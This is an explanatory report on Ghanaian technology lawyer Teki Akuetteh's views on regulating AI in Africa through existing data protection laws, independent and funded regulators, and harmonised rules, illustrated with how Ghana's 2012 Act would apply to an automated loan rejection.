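# Teki Akuetteh's public positions on regulating AI in African countries

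## Who Teki Akuetteh is, and the laws and regulators in question

Teki Akuetteh is a Ghanaian technology lawyer who set up Ghana's data protection regulator and later founded the Africa Digital Rights Hub, a research and advocacy organisation. She has taken four main public positions on how African states should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and the data it runs on. She says governments should start from the data protection laws they already have, and should fund regulators that are independent of both ministers and companies. She also wants African countries to make their laws work together without making them identical, which she calls harmonisation, and to write rules that protect people without shutting out small firms. Most of what she has said is about data in general, so how it applies to AI often has to be inferred.

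### From drafting Ghana's laws to chairing its regulator

Akuetteh learned this area of law by helping Ghana's government write the Electronic Communications Act and the Electronic Transactions Act, both of 2008, and the Data Protection Act of 2012. Africa Digital Rights Hub's official biography, *Ms. Teki Akuetteh*, lists all three but misprints the year of the Electronic Transactions Act as 2012. In an interview, University of Oxford's *Teki Akuetteh, Africa Digital Rights Hub*, she recalled that a World Bank project covered her pay because the state could not match what telecom companies paid people with her expertise. She then became the first executive director of the Data Protection Commission, which enforces the 2012 Act, and stayed until July 2017. She is a senior partner at Nsiah Akuetteh & Co., an Accra law firm that specialises in technology and telecoms.

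The communications minister removed her from the Commission, though the biography calls this her "exit". MyJoyOnline reported that she later sued the Attorney General, the ministry, the minister and the Commission itself, arguing that the letter ending her appointment broke the constitution, the Data Protection Act and labour law. Modern Ghana's *Former CEO Of Data Protection Commission Sued Govt After Supreme Court Ruling* reports that she sued after the Supreme Court ruled that heads of public corporations belong to the public services and that an incoming government cannot dismiss them at will. She wanted the court to void the dismissal, declare her successor's appointment unlawful and award pay and damages. Both outlets covered her claim, not a judgment, so they are evidence only of what she alleged. The episode is relevant to her argument that regulators need independence, because a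 minister ended her own tenure as a regulator.

Eight years later, she returned to the Commission as chair of its new governing board. Samuel Nartey George, the minister for communication, digital technology and innovations, swore in the board on 30 July 2025, as Benamara reported in *Ghana Takes Major Step Towards Secure Digital Future* (2025). The other members include the head of the human rights commission and people from the central bank, the telecoms regulator and the statistical service. George told the board to start at once on a national data governance framework that would fit Ghana's digital economy and AI strategies. According to Sowah's government account of the ceremony, *Communication Minister Charges New Data Protection Board to Deliver National Governance Framework*, he also wanted the board to give strategic direction without micromanaging, and he planned to turn the Commission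 into a full authority with stronger powers and offices across the country. In her quoted reply, which does not mention AI, Akuetteh said that data protection "must become a core pillar of Ghana's digital future".

The law that the Commission enforces may soon cover AI explicitly. In late February 2026 George announced that the government was drafting a new Data Protection Bill to cover AI systems, automated decisions and transfers of data abroad (Marfo, *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI*, 2026). If Parliament passes the bill and leaves enforcement with the Commission, Akuetteh will chair the board of the body that regulates much of Ghana's AI. As chair, she knows the institution from the inside and has an interest in its growth. She made her earlier statements as head of a non-governmental organisation, but anything she has said since July 2025 may also reflect the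 duties of a public office.

### The Hub and its summit

The Africa Digital Rights Hub, where Akuetteh is executive director, is a not-for-profit think tank, according to the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*. She explained its purpose in the University of Oxford interview. While working for the government, she had noticed that few people understood digital rights well enough to put the new laws into practice, and that telecom companies had hired most of those who did. She said a non-governmental organisation could bring in consultants, publish findings quickly and gather the interested parties in one room, which is hard to do from within a ministry. *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* (2024), a report from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, later cited the Hub as an example of such an organisation. This is weaker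 support than it appears, because the report's findings come from interviews that include one with Akuetteh.

The Hub's best-known activity is the annual Data Protection Africa Summit, which began in 2018. The Africa Digital Rights Hub's *The Data Protection Africa Summit 2023* (2024), the official record of the sixth summit, thanks sponsors including the Hewlett Foundation, Meta, Google and Akuetteh's own law firm. Meta's head of privacy policy for the region sat on two panels at that summit. The 2025 summit, in Accra, drew more than 500 delegates, according to *Advancing smart data privacy across Africa* by the GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, which ran a masterclass there. The Hub partnered with Ghana's Commission for that event, four months after Akuetteh became chair of the Commission's board. The November 2026 summit took place in Lagos, and allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026)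 names Nigeria's regulator as the organiser.

Regulators, large companies and campaigners all meet at the summit. Because companies sponsor it, a summit recommendation may have come from a company that data protection law would bind, but the sponsorship is not evidence that sponsors shaped Akuetteh's views.

She has sat on the data governance committee of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, according to *Teki Akuetteh*, a speaker profile from the Network of African Data Protection Authorities (NADPA). Her membership shows that people in the field sought her advice on AI and data, but not what advice she gave.

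### Data protection laws and the authorities that enforce them

A data protection law limits how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides what the data is for, and some fall on "processors", which handle data on a controller's behalf.

Under data protection law, a company that lends money through a phone app, for example, needs a lawful ground, such as consent, before it uses an applicant's data. It must explain what it will do with the data, collect no more than the purpose requires, and keep the data accurate and secure. The applicant can ask to see what the company holds and, in many countries, can object if software alone refuses the loan. Such a refusal is an example of automated decision-making, in which a machine makes a decision about a person without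 meaningful human involvement. *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 39 African countries with data protection laws, 35 of which recognised a right not to be subject to such decisions.

At the 2023 summit, an audience member asked whether former employees could make an employer delete their records. The panel answered that Ghana's Act gives them that right, but the Africa Digital Rights Hub report says it may be hard to put into practice.

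Ghana passed its Act in 2012, six years before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR has since become the model for other governments, and CIGI notes that African governments have drawn on it with their own variations.

A data protection authority is the public regulator that enforces data protection law. It explains the rules, checks whether organisations follow them and acts against those that do not. In Ghana, the Commission published an enforcement notice in November 2025 telling non-compliant organisations to comply, and announced sanctions from January 2026, as Dankwah reported in *Africa cannot build a thriving digital market being consumers of foreign technologies* (2025). Offenders can face fines and imprisonment under the Act, according to MyJoyOnline. Other countries have already punished offenders. Uganda obtained its first criminal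 conviction over personal data in July 2025, and a director of a digital lender went to prison for using people's data without consent. Nigeria's regulator fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 500,000 dollars. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) covers both cases.

According to the Africa Digital Rights Hub report, the regulator in Mauritius already audits some AI developers for compliance with data protection law. The IAPP found that regulators elsewhere have mostly carried out studies, issued guidelines and announced plans, and in extreme cases have suspended the use of technologies such as facial recognition.

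At the continental level, the African Union adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014. It binds the states that ratify it. The generative AI panel at the 2023 summit described it as not binding on African Union members, which is right only in the sense that membership alone does not commit a country to the treaty. The panel also called it a blueprint for a national law, which is a better description for countries that have not ratified it.

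### How many countries have a law and a working regulator

CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 African countries with data protection laws and 37 with operational authorities as of April 2026, in its *Data Governance Across Africa*. Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi are among the newest, with laws of June 2025, September 2025 and January 2026, according to a campaign group's statement that MyJoyOnline carried. The often-quoted figure of about 36 of 54 countries with data protection rules is well out of date. It comes from Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024) and dates from early that year.

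Neither of CIPIT's numbers is exact. In its summary, CIPIT also counts seven countries without a general law, although 44 out of 54 would leave ten. Yellow Card, a payments technology company, published a count of 45 laws and 39 working authorities in the same month, WeeTracker reported. The two organisations probably classified borderline cases differently, such as an authority that exists in law but has barely started work. The total number of African countries also varies between sources, because the African Union counts the Sahrawi Republic among its 55 members and the United Nations does not include it.

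The two counts differ by only one or two countries, which hardly affects Akuetteh's case. On either count, more than four in five African countries have a law to start from, and roughly two in three have an operational regulator. But a regulator can count as operational even if it has too few staff or a minister can dismiss its head.

### What Akuetteh has said, and where

The fullest statement of her views is the University of Oxford interview, part of a series on how African governments negotiate digital partnerships. It is undated, but the 2024 CIGI report lists it among its contents, so she gave it in 2024 at the latest, before she became chair of the Commission's board. She talked at length about regulators' funding, harmonisation and the role of civil society. AI came up once in her answers, when she worried about building Africa's future on AI technology that Africans do not own. The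 interviewer asked how much freedom African states have given new European laws, including the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. Akuetteh talked about the GDPR in reply, saying that African countries were finding they had to adapt it to their own circumstances. She did not say the same of the AI Act, though it is reasonable to think she would. She also did not discuss the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding plan that the AU's Executive Council approved in July 2024, according to Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*.

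The 2023 summit report needs more care, because it sums up each panel as if the speakers had agreed on everything. Proposals from its generative AI panel include a clearance system to check and license AI before anyone deploys it in Africa, and a preference for broad principles over detailed AI statutes that would soon be obsolete. Akuetteh opened the event and runs the organisation behind it, but these proposals can't be attributed to her on that basis because she was not on the panel.

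She gave a keynote on the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), whose agreement includes a protocol on digital trade, and the report summarises it under her name. The summary is the best evidence for her views on small firms, for which she wanted simpler laws, clearer obligations and tailored support. However, it is a paraphrase by her own staff and does not mention AI. She also joined the panel that followed, with six other people, but the report again merges the panellists' answers, so none of their recommendations can safely be attributed to her.

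There is less evidence of her views since 2024. A statement she signed on 12 November 2025 announced that year's summit, which MyJoyOnline (2025) described as an event about how innovation can thrive alongside privacy and security. A second report of the announcement, GhanaWeb's *Defining Africa's Digital Future* (2025), lists AI among the technologies that make protecting personal information both urgent and an opportunity. The statement introduces an organisation's conference and commits her to little. Dankwah's report on the opening quotes the minister, the Commission's acting director and the chair of the Hub's board, but not Akuetteh.

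Two other sources are less useful than they appear. Serious Privacy's *Privacy in Africa* describes her podcast episode as covering the growth of enforcement, public awareness and the role of telecoms, and does not list AI among the topics. eLearning Africa's *Teki Akuetteh* has a banner for the June 2026 conference in Accra, but the only session listed on her profile is from May 2023 and dealt with digital skills for young people.

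## Using existing data protection laws to govern AI

Akuetteh bases her case for building on existing law on what African data protection laws already have in common. In the University of Oxford interview, she said that countries agree privacy is a fundamental right and that many have laws built on the same key principles. In her view, countries differ in implementation, including how independent each regulator is and how well it enforces the law. She was discussing how countries could align their rules, not AI, so the idea that governments should regulate AI through these laws is an inference from her position.

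It is reasonable to infer that existing data protection laws can govern some uses of AI, because AI systems that score, identify or profile people need personal data, and organisations that handle such data already have legal duties. Some regulators have applied those duties to AI without waiting for an AI statute. Senegal's authority refused an application to use facial recognition at a workplace and required a less intrusive way of recording attendance, according to *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a seven-country survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a global privacy organisation. The authority in Mauritius has published a guide on health data and AI.

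Other writers have made the argument about AI directly. In *Looking into the crystal ball*, the think tank ECDPM called properly enforcing data protection laws the first step towards AI regulation. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* criticises current policy for disregarding the rules and skills that governments already have for data, algorithms and automation. According to the Africa Digital Rights Hub, the AI panel at Akuetteh's 2023 summit agreed that the core principles of data protection law apply to AI, but accepted that lawmakers may have left gaps they could not foresee.

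### Adapting European law

Akuetteh's remarks on adapting the GDPR make clear that countries can build on their existing laws without keeping them as copies of Europe's. Angola's 2025 draft revision of its data protection law is an example of such adaptation. It explicitly covers credit scoring, one of the earliest uses of AI in Africa. Lenders would need consent to process credit data, and would have to explain the algorithm and criteria behind a decision and tell applicants when a credit report led to a refusal. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with the automated decision-making provisions in other African laws, which mostly imitate Article 22 of the GDPR, and notes that the EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. Angola's draft thus takes a similar approach to the AI Act on one local problem, without reproducing the whole Act.

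Staying close to European law can still be sensible for a country that wants the European Commission to recognise its data protection as adequate. Mauritius sought this recognition to make it easier for European companies to send data to its outsourcing firms, and it amended its first data protection law twice to match European rules more closely. But the EU is now considering changes to its own data protection rules, so a close copy may need regular revision.

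### How Ghana's Act applies to a rejected loan

Suppose a trader in Kumasi applies for a loan through a phone app. The lender's model scores her on her repayment history and phone records and rejects her within seconds. Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* applies to the lender from the moment it collects her data.

The lender commits an offence if it processes personal data without registering with the Data Protection Commission. Under section 20, it also needs the trader's consent unless it can rely on one of five other grounds, such as a contract with her or its own legitimate interest. Whatever the ground, the data must be relevant and not excessive. That makes it hard to justify copying her whole contact list, especially as the people on it have not consented.

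The Act also covers the records of past borrowers on which the lender trained its model. The lender can reuse them only for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them. Predicting repayment from old repayment records probably qualifies. The lender could not lawfully buy another company's customer records instead, because the Act makes it an offence to buy or sell personal data.

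After the rejection, the trader can ask what data the lender holds about her, where it came from and who may receive it. The lender has 40 days to answer. If the decision was based solely on automated processing, section 35 also entitles her to know the logic behind it. But the lender can withhold that logic if it is a trade secret, and many lenders would say that a scoring model is one. The lender could also argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing because an employee made it by clicking "confirm".

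Under section 33, she can ask the lender to correct an error in her file, such as a loan listed as unpaid that she has repaid. The lender must either correct it or give her credible evidence that the record is right. If they still disagree, she can have a note of her request attached to the record. If the lender does correct the error, it must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, which might include other lenders. The section does not require the lender to reconsider her application.

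Section 41 of the Act lets people demand that no decision that significantly affects them be based solely on automated processing. If an organisation makes such a decision anyway, it must tell the person, who then has 21 days to ask for reconsideration. However, section 41(4) excludes decisions made while considering whether to enter into a contract with that person. A loan is a contract, so the section appears not to cover the trader's rejected application. The IAPP's count of 35 African countries that recognise a right against automated decisions may therefore overstate how many people could use that right against a lender.

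Mauritian law seems to offer more protection than Ghana's. According to the Africa Digital Rights Hub, a panellist at the 2023 summit said it is technology-neutral and prohibits automated decisions about people. The actual provision is probably less strict. Article 22 of the GDPR, which most African versions follow, allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, as long as the person can ask for a human to intervene. If Mauritian law follows the same pattern, a rejected loan applicant there could insist that a person review her case, whereas a lender in Ghana could refuse her request.

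### What the Act misses

The trader's rights cover only data about her, but a model can reject women more often than men even if every record it uses is accurate. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found consistent bias against small firms led by women. At one large Nigerian lender, the approval rate was 23% lower for women than for men, although women's repayment record was 17% better. TechCabal does not explain how the auditors calculated either figure, so the figures are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. A rejected woman could not discover this bias through an access request, because she would need to see other applicants' results.

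A regulator could discover bias in a lender's model under Ghana's Data Protection Act. Anyone affected by the processing of personal data can ask the Data Protection Commission to assess whether the processing is lawful. The Act also permits the use of data on race or ethnic origin to find and eliminate discrimination, with safeguards. But it does not require lenders to test their models for bias, and it sets no standard for how much difference between groups is too much.

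Section 57 already allows the minister to list kinds of processing that are likely to cause substantial damage or distress. An organisation that wants to start such processing must first wait up to 28 days while the Commission considers whether the processing is likely to comply with the Act. If the minister listed automated credit scoring, Ghana would have a basic check before launch without a new statute. The check would be weak, because the lender could go ahead if the Commission did not answer in time.

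Ghana's 2012 Data Protection Act is harder to apply to developers abroad. On paper, section 45 covers foreign controllers when the information comes partly or wholly from Ghana, although the Future of Privacy Forum says the Act does not extend to foreign companies that offer goods or services there. The larger gap arises when a company trains a model elsewhere, on other people's data, and sells it to a Ghanaian lender. If the developer never handles the loan applicants' data, the Act puts the duties on the lender, which may not know how the model works.

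Data protection law does not cover AI harms that involve no personal data. For example, a model that reads satellite images could give farmers bad planting advice that ruins a harvest. The Act also gives the state a wide exemption for processing in the interests of public order, national security or the "public interest". Police could therefore use facial recognition without following rules that bind a shop using the same software.

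### Data protection terms in government contracts

A government can impose requirements on a technology supplier through its contract, even if the supplier is abroad. Akuetteh recommended this in the University of Oxford interview, citing suppliers such as Amazon, Huawei and telecom companies. She said governments should include data protection impact assessments in the work plan, along with compliance with data protection and cybersecurity rules. An impact assessment is a written check, made before a system is used, of the risks it poses to people whose data it handles. She wanted these requirements in the call for proposals so that officials could judge bidders on them. She did not mention AI here, but the advice would also apply to a ministry buying a system that detects benefit fraud or recognises faces.

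The strongest argument for her proposal is that a government has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still reject a supplier that refuses to explain its system. A ministry can also write better tenders without a new law. Akuetteh had seen a similar approach work on a small scale in World Bank projects, where a foreign consultant drafting a law for Ghana had to work with a local law firm. However, a supplier may write a reassuring assessment of its own product, and officials need enough expertise to challenge it. Government contract terms also would not protect the trader in Kumasi, whose lender is a private company.

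Ghana may turn part of this idea into law. The *Data Protection Bill, 2025*, a draft published by Ghana's Ministry of Communications, would bar government departments from making deals involving personal data with anyone who lacks a valid registration certificate. The rule explicitly covers procurement contracts and software services, and a foreign supplier could use a certificate from its own country's regulator. It is weaker than Akuetteh's proposal because registration shows that a supplier has signed up with a regulator but reveals little about a particular system. A contract that broke the rule would also remain valid, and the department, not the supplier, would face the penalty.

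### Whether AI needs its own statute

Chinasa Okolo, writing for Brookings in 2024, supported regulating AI through data governance but thought existing rules needed an overhaul, because large language models and the growing use of data workers, such as people who label training examples, had changed how companies produce and use data. Okolo wanted the rules to cover data quality, transparency and responsible data sharing, and to protect data workers. Protecting these workers would extend data protection law well beyond privacy, since an underpaid labeller's complaint is about labour.

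Others doubt that amendments will be enough. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's work in Africa, told TechCabal that current laws "really don't cover all aspects of digital governance". South Africa's AI policy framework discusses a possible AI Act to complement the country's data protection law, and some national AI strategies acknowledge that rules on automated decisions alone may not address AI's harms. NewsGhana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results* reports that Ghana's main American business group called for clearer AI rules as the government rolled out its new AI strategy.

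The best reply is that a new statute would not by itself give regulators the capacity to enforce it, and King'Ori herself named their limited capacity as the main difficulty with the laws already in force. Amendments can also add substantial new duties. Botswana replaced its 2018 law in 2024 and introduced impact assessments.

This reply works well for decisions about individuals, such as loans, jobs and benefits, because the missing duties fit naturally into data protection law, but not for the farmer given the wrong planting advice. Lawmakers can also put too much into a data protection law. A bill in Nigeria would use the data protection statute to make social media companies open local offices, and civil society groups object that this may go beyond the law's purpose. People who favour special data protection rules for AI also disagree about whether those rules should be stricter or looser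 than the general ones, a debate that *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence* describes as unresolved.

The choice depends largely on which harms a government wants to prevent first. Akuetteh's starting point is sound for harms that come from decisions about people, provided that governments amend their data protection laws. Governments will need other legislation for other harms, which could be consumer or product safety law and need not be a single AI Act.

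### Where the bills stand in late 2026

Kenya is pursuing both a dedicated AI law and changes to its data protection law. Senator Karen Nyamu introduced an Artificial Intelligence Bill in the Senate on 19 February 2026, TechCabal reported. Proposed changes to Kenya's Data Protection Act would strengthen the right to object to decisions made solely by AI or other automated systems.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes two bills to amend Nigeria's 2023 data protection law. One, on social media, had reached its second reading in the Senate. The other, from 2025, would require app developers to register with the regulator and carry out impact assessments every year. The Forum found few updates on either bill's progress, and neither is a general AI law.

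Ghana's ministry introduced its draft law on 17 October 2025 and took public comments until 28 November. Almost a year later, the Commission's executive director, Arnold Kavaarpuo, said the 2012 Act was still under review, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* (2026). He expected the new law to introduce impact assessments and raise penalties. Six members of parliament have proposed a narrower change to the 2012 Act that would require parliamentary approval before medical data leaves the country, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026).

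The 2025 draft from Ghana's Ministry of Communications would help the trader in Kumasi, though less clearly than it should. Clause 53 would require technology-driven decisions to be explainable, contestable and subject to human oversight. Systems used in banking and finance would undergo regular audits. If an impact assessment showed a high risk to people's rights, the lender would need the regulator's approval before going ahead. But clause 65 keeps the old exclusion for decisions about whether to enter into a contract, and clause 54 keeps the trade-secret exception. The exclusion applies only to clause 65, so the trader could argue that clause 53 still entitles her to contest the refusal. The lender would argue that the specific exclusion overrides the general rule. Parliament could settle this by deleting the exclusion before passing the bill.

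## Money, staff and independence for regulators

Ghana's draft bill would give the Data Protection Commission much more work, including approving high-risk systems before lenders can use them. Speaking about data protection authorities in general rather than AI, Akuetteh said in the University of Oxford interview that governments sometimes don't know what these institutions cost to run. She wants governments to decide what kind of institution they are building, analyse its costs and allocate the money before work begins.

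Akuetteh said an authority needs premises, technology, competent staff and money to raise public awareness. Awareness matters because people rarely complain about a breach of rights they have never heard of, and a small regulator relies on complaints to learn what to investigate.

Her main example is Ghana. A World Bank project helped the country pass its technology laws, and the second phase, e-Transform, included money for the Commission to implement the Data Protection Act. She said the money was not enough, though she gave no amounts. Hiring was also difficult because telecom companies competed for the same people. Donor money can ease both problems while a project lasts.

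### How short of money the authorities are

The interviewer told Akuetteh that African authorities have a tenth of the average budget of their Western counterparts, but gave no source for the figure. Akuetteh neither confirmed nor disputed it.

The regulators themselves provide better evidence. For *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022) held a roundtable with African and Latin American authorities and eight further interviews, and found that the two main obstacles were a lack of resources and threats to independence. Authorities without enough money struggled to recruit experts, investigate and take on large technology companies. Regulators have an interest in saying that they need more money, but other evidence supports them. South Africa's regulator is among the best resourced on the continent, yet it has reported that it is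 short of money and cannot keep skilled staff, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 and had still not appointed a commission more than a decade later.

In Ghana, one of Akuetteh's successors as executive director of the Data Protection Commission complained that it could not afford enough vehicles and fuel (Graphic Online, *Data Protection Centre cries for resources*). The Commission has since bought two pickups with money it raised itself (Acquah, 2026, *Data Protection Commission acquires vehicles to boost nationwide enforcement*). It wants to extend its services to all sixteen regions (Data Protection Commission, *Data Protection Commission Acquires New Vehicles to Expand Regional and Enforcement Operations*). Two pickups are not enough for that, and the deputy minister held a ceremony to hand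 them over, which suggests that such purchases are unusual.

The Commission has nevertheless become more active. News Ghana's *Ghana Issues Fines Warning as Data Enforcement Era Begins* reports that in 2025 it audited organisations in key sectors, trained more than 800 data protection officers and ran an awareness campaign that reached an estimated 25 million people. The trained officers oversee compliance inside organisations, so they do not add to the Commission's staff. The 25 million would be most of Ghana's population, but a campaign's reach is weak evidence of how many people now know their rights. None of this shows how many investigators the Commission employs or whether its income has kept up with its plans.

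Costing the regulator first could give a reluctant government an excuse to delay. Ghana passed its law before it had enough money to enforce it and still ended up with a working regulator. Uganda's regulator had only about three years of enforcement experience in 2024, and the country secured its first criminal conviction the following year. But Akuetteh asked for a cost analysis and an initial allocation, not for full funding before a law can pass. Even a modest budget would have forced Lesotho's government to say when its commission would open.

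### Independence from ministers

A data protection authority has to regulate the government that funds it. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson found that problems with funding and independence often make each other worse, particularly when a parent ministry or the executive controls the authority's budget. The public sector then becomes the hardest part of the economy to regulate, even as it collects more data.

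This happened in Argentina, as its former regulator Eduardo Bertoni recounts in the foreword to their study. In 2000 Congress passed a law under which the president would appoint the head of the new authority with the Senate's approval. The president vetoed that part, citing the budget, and a year later put the office inside the justice ministry, where the minister could dismiss its head like any other employee. Argentina had this weaker regulator for well over a decade, partly because its politicians had not settled how to pay for a stronger one. Reforms in 2017 moved the authority into an independent agency with its own budget and a director whom the president could not fire without Congress. The 2000 law also set the maximum fine at 100,000 pesos, then worth 100,000 dollars, but by 2022 inflation had reduced it to about 500 dollars.

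Many African regulators are similarly exposed. Abdulrauf notes in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* that almost all international data protection agreements, including the Malabo Convention, call for independent authorities. But Data Protection Africa's 2023 survey of 36 countries, *How independent are African data protection authorities?*, found that only 11 clearly protected the heads of their authorities from undue removal. Another 11 did not, and the law was ambiguous in the remaining 14.

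The same survey found that authorities in 22 countries could accept outside funding or raise their own revenue. Such income makes it harder for a minister to punish a regulator by cutting its budget. It can also distort the regulator's priorities, because one that depends on registration fees has a reason to pursue unregistered businesses before it investigates a harmful algorithm.

Adu-Daako (2024) criticised Ghana's Commission for its silence on the privacy risks of the Ghana Card, the national identity card, and linked that silence to weak independence and funding. The criticism came before Akuetteh's return, and the Commission may have had other reasons for staying quiet.

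The board she now chairs is close to the state. Besides the members already described, it includes the head of the government's information technology agency and a member of parliament, according to Benamara. Sowah (2025) reports that a ministry nominee was due to join later. The minister also asked the board to support a Data Harmonization Act, which would link separate government databases through one central exchange. The board would then be helping to build a system that the Commission's own staff would presumably have to check for compliance with data protection law. At the swearing-in, Akuetteh pledged the board's full commitment to the minister's vision, but this was a courtesy and is weak evidence about her independence. A better test will be whether the Commission publicly challenges a government database.

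The 2025 draft bill from Ghana's Ministry of Communications would turn the Commission into an authority with its own funds and borrowing powers, but the bill includes a clause on ministerial directives. The independence the new authority gains will depend heavily on how narrowly Parliament defines those directives.

### Money from companies

Akuetteh thinks donors can support a regulator if they leave it independent. In the University of Oxford interview, she said funding from governments or international organisations was fine, but she would not recommend direct funding from corporations, though she acknowledged that the law typically allows both. She was concerned about independence. A regulator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to investigate that company.

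Her distinction is sensible, because a data protection authority is unlikely ever to have to fine the World Bank, but it is a little too generous to donors. The World Bank has interests too, since it pays for government technology projects that the authority may later need to investigate.

Nigeria shows how hard the rule is to follow. In February 2025, after investigating for about 17 months, its regulator announced a $32.8 million fine against Meta for privacy violations. It wrote off the fine that October in return for promises about Meta's future conduct, according to allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* suggests that Meta paid the full amount. But it also reports that the regulator set aside its orders and Meta agreed to remedial steps, which fits allAfrica's account better.

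In June 2026 the regulator launched a two-year programme with Meta's support. The Guardian Nigeria's *NDPC, Meta launch initiative to strengthen data protection in Nigeria* traces the programme to the settlement. Its aims include public awareness and "institutional capacity", allAfrica reported. ITWeb Africa's *Meta backs NDPC in landmark privacy initiative* presented it as a victory for an African regulator that had compelled a technology giant to invest in protecting its users. That is a fair reading if Meta is paying for public education that it would not otherwise have funded. If the money pays for the regulator's own staff or equipment, the arrangement is much closer to what Akuetteh warned against. In either case, the regulator gave up a large fine and now has a joint project with a company it may need to investigate again.

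Regulators have good reason to accept such help. At the November 2026 summit in Lagos, Nigeria's commissioner, Vincent Olatunji, said the job would be "absolutely impossible" without partners, given the country's population and the amount of data that organisations now process, allAfrica reported.

Company money can also reach regulators indirectly. In 2025 Google commissioned a research organisation to design a training toolkit on AI accountability and impact assessments for African data protection authorities, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Akuetteh's rule, as she worded it, concerns only direct funding, so it would allow this. But training can influence a regulator more than a cash grant would, because it shapes what officials think a compliant AI system looks like. Regulators could reduce the risk by publishing the materials and asking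 independent experts to review them.

### The Hub's sponsors and civil society's role

Akuetteh's own organisation, the Africa Digital Rights Hub, takes money from technology companies. Meta and Google sponsored its 2023 summit, and Meta sponsored the 2024 summit, for which Google was not listed as a sponsor, according to the Hub's *Data Protection Africa Summit 2024*. At the 2024 summit, Akuetteh sat on a panel with Meta's head of privacy policy for the region, and at the closing ceremony she honoured Meta as one of the summit's long-standing partners.

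The Hub's sponsorship does not contradict her advice, which was about regulators. A civil society organisation cannot fine Meta or order it to hand over documents, and Meta can ignore its recommendations. Sponsorship could still make the Hub gentler on its sponsors, but it would not corrupt a legal decision. She did not discuss the Hub's sponsors in the Oxford interview, so this defence is an inference from her position.

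The defence is weaker when a regulator helps to run the summit. Uganda's regulator co-organised and sponsored the 2024 event, so Meta helped to pay for a conference run partly by an authority with power over its business in Uganda. Helping to pay for a conference benefits a regulator much less than funding its budget would, but publishing what each sponsor paid would let outsiders judge how much the organisers depended on any one company.

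Akuetteh thinks civil society can do work that governments can't yet afford, such as research and bringing interested parties together. At the 2024 summit, a panel she moderated discussed research by FSD Uganda, which works on access to finance, into whether people understood the terms and conditions of digital services. The research led to a recommendation that companies provide short summaries of the main risks. An authority with few staff could use such findings without running its own survey.

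She also wants civil society to hold governments to account, in court if necessary. In the University of Oxford interview, she gave the example of litigation over Kenya's digital identity number, the Huduma Namba. She said the litigation led to the country's data protection law, but did not explain how much it contributed. The example shows why outside organisations are useful, because a regulator cannot challenge a government scheme if the law that would create the regulator does not exist yet. Individuals can also sue, but she noted that this can be expensive. Even a successful lawsuit does not replace routine inspections, and campaigners have no general right to inspect a lender's model.

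### Whether these authorities can supervise AI

A panel at the 2024 summit discussed whether countries needed a new kind of regulator for AI and concluded that existing data protection authorities could do the job if they worked with regulators with expertise in particular industries, according to Africa Digital Rights Hub. For instance, an authority could write guidelines for the financial sector with the central bank. Akuetteh was not on the panel. Drudeisha Madhub, a panellist who heads Mauritius's authority, had an interest in that conclusion. But Madhub had just given a keynote that listed shortages of money and expertise, and the difficulty of regulating large technology companies, among the obstacles to enforcement.

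Pria Chetty, then the incoming executive director of the think tank Research ICT Africa, was more doubtful after a 2025 AI summit in Kigali. In *Global Summit on AI in Africa*, Chetty described data regulators as at a point of "existential reflection" and argued that their work was distant from what people were doing with data. Their mandate is to protect privacy and access to information, but many people also want a share of the economic benefits of data. Chetty thought regulators had to clarify their mandates to remain relevant.

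These views are compatible, because the panel mainly discussed whether authorities have the legal standing to regulate AI, while Chetty asked whether the authorities' work matches how people use data. Mauritius already audits some AI developers, so an African authority can do this work. But Mauritius had 18 years of data protection experience by 2024, and it would be rash to expect as much from an authority that opened last year.

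Working with sector regulators, which Cenfri also recommends, would help with the rejected loan application in Kumasi, because the central bank understands lending and the Commission understands the applicant's data rights. But to find out whether the lender's model treats women unfairly, one of them needs staff who can test it, and cooperation won't provide those skills if neither institution has them. A lender or telecom company may well offer people with those skills more money. By Akuetteh's reasoning, the government should work out what the audits in Ghana's draft bill will cost before Parliament votes on it.

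## Common African rules, the African Union's AI strategy and room for innovation

Regulators that cannot each afford specialists to test AI could share them if their countries' laws allow it. In the University of Oxford interview, Akuetteh put harmonisation first when asked what African leaders should focus on over the next five years. She was talking about digital laws in general, so applying her answer to AI is an inference.

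Akuetteh wants countries to find common ground in their laws and work around the differences. She thinks Africans too often assume that harmonisation requires every country to pass the same law. Ghana, for example, gives a lender 40 days to answer a request for personal data. If a neighbour allowed only 30, the two countries could harmonise their rules without either amending its law, as long as each accepted the other's deadline as adequate.

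To show why unity matters, Akuetteh said the GDPR would have had much less effect if only one or two European countries had adopted it. The GDPR is an awkward example for her, because it applies directly in every EU member state with limited room for national variation, which is close to the uniformity she warns against. But the African Union cannot legislate for its members in that way, which is a good reason to prefer her looser approach.

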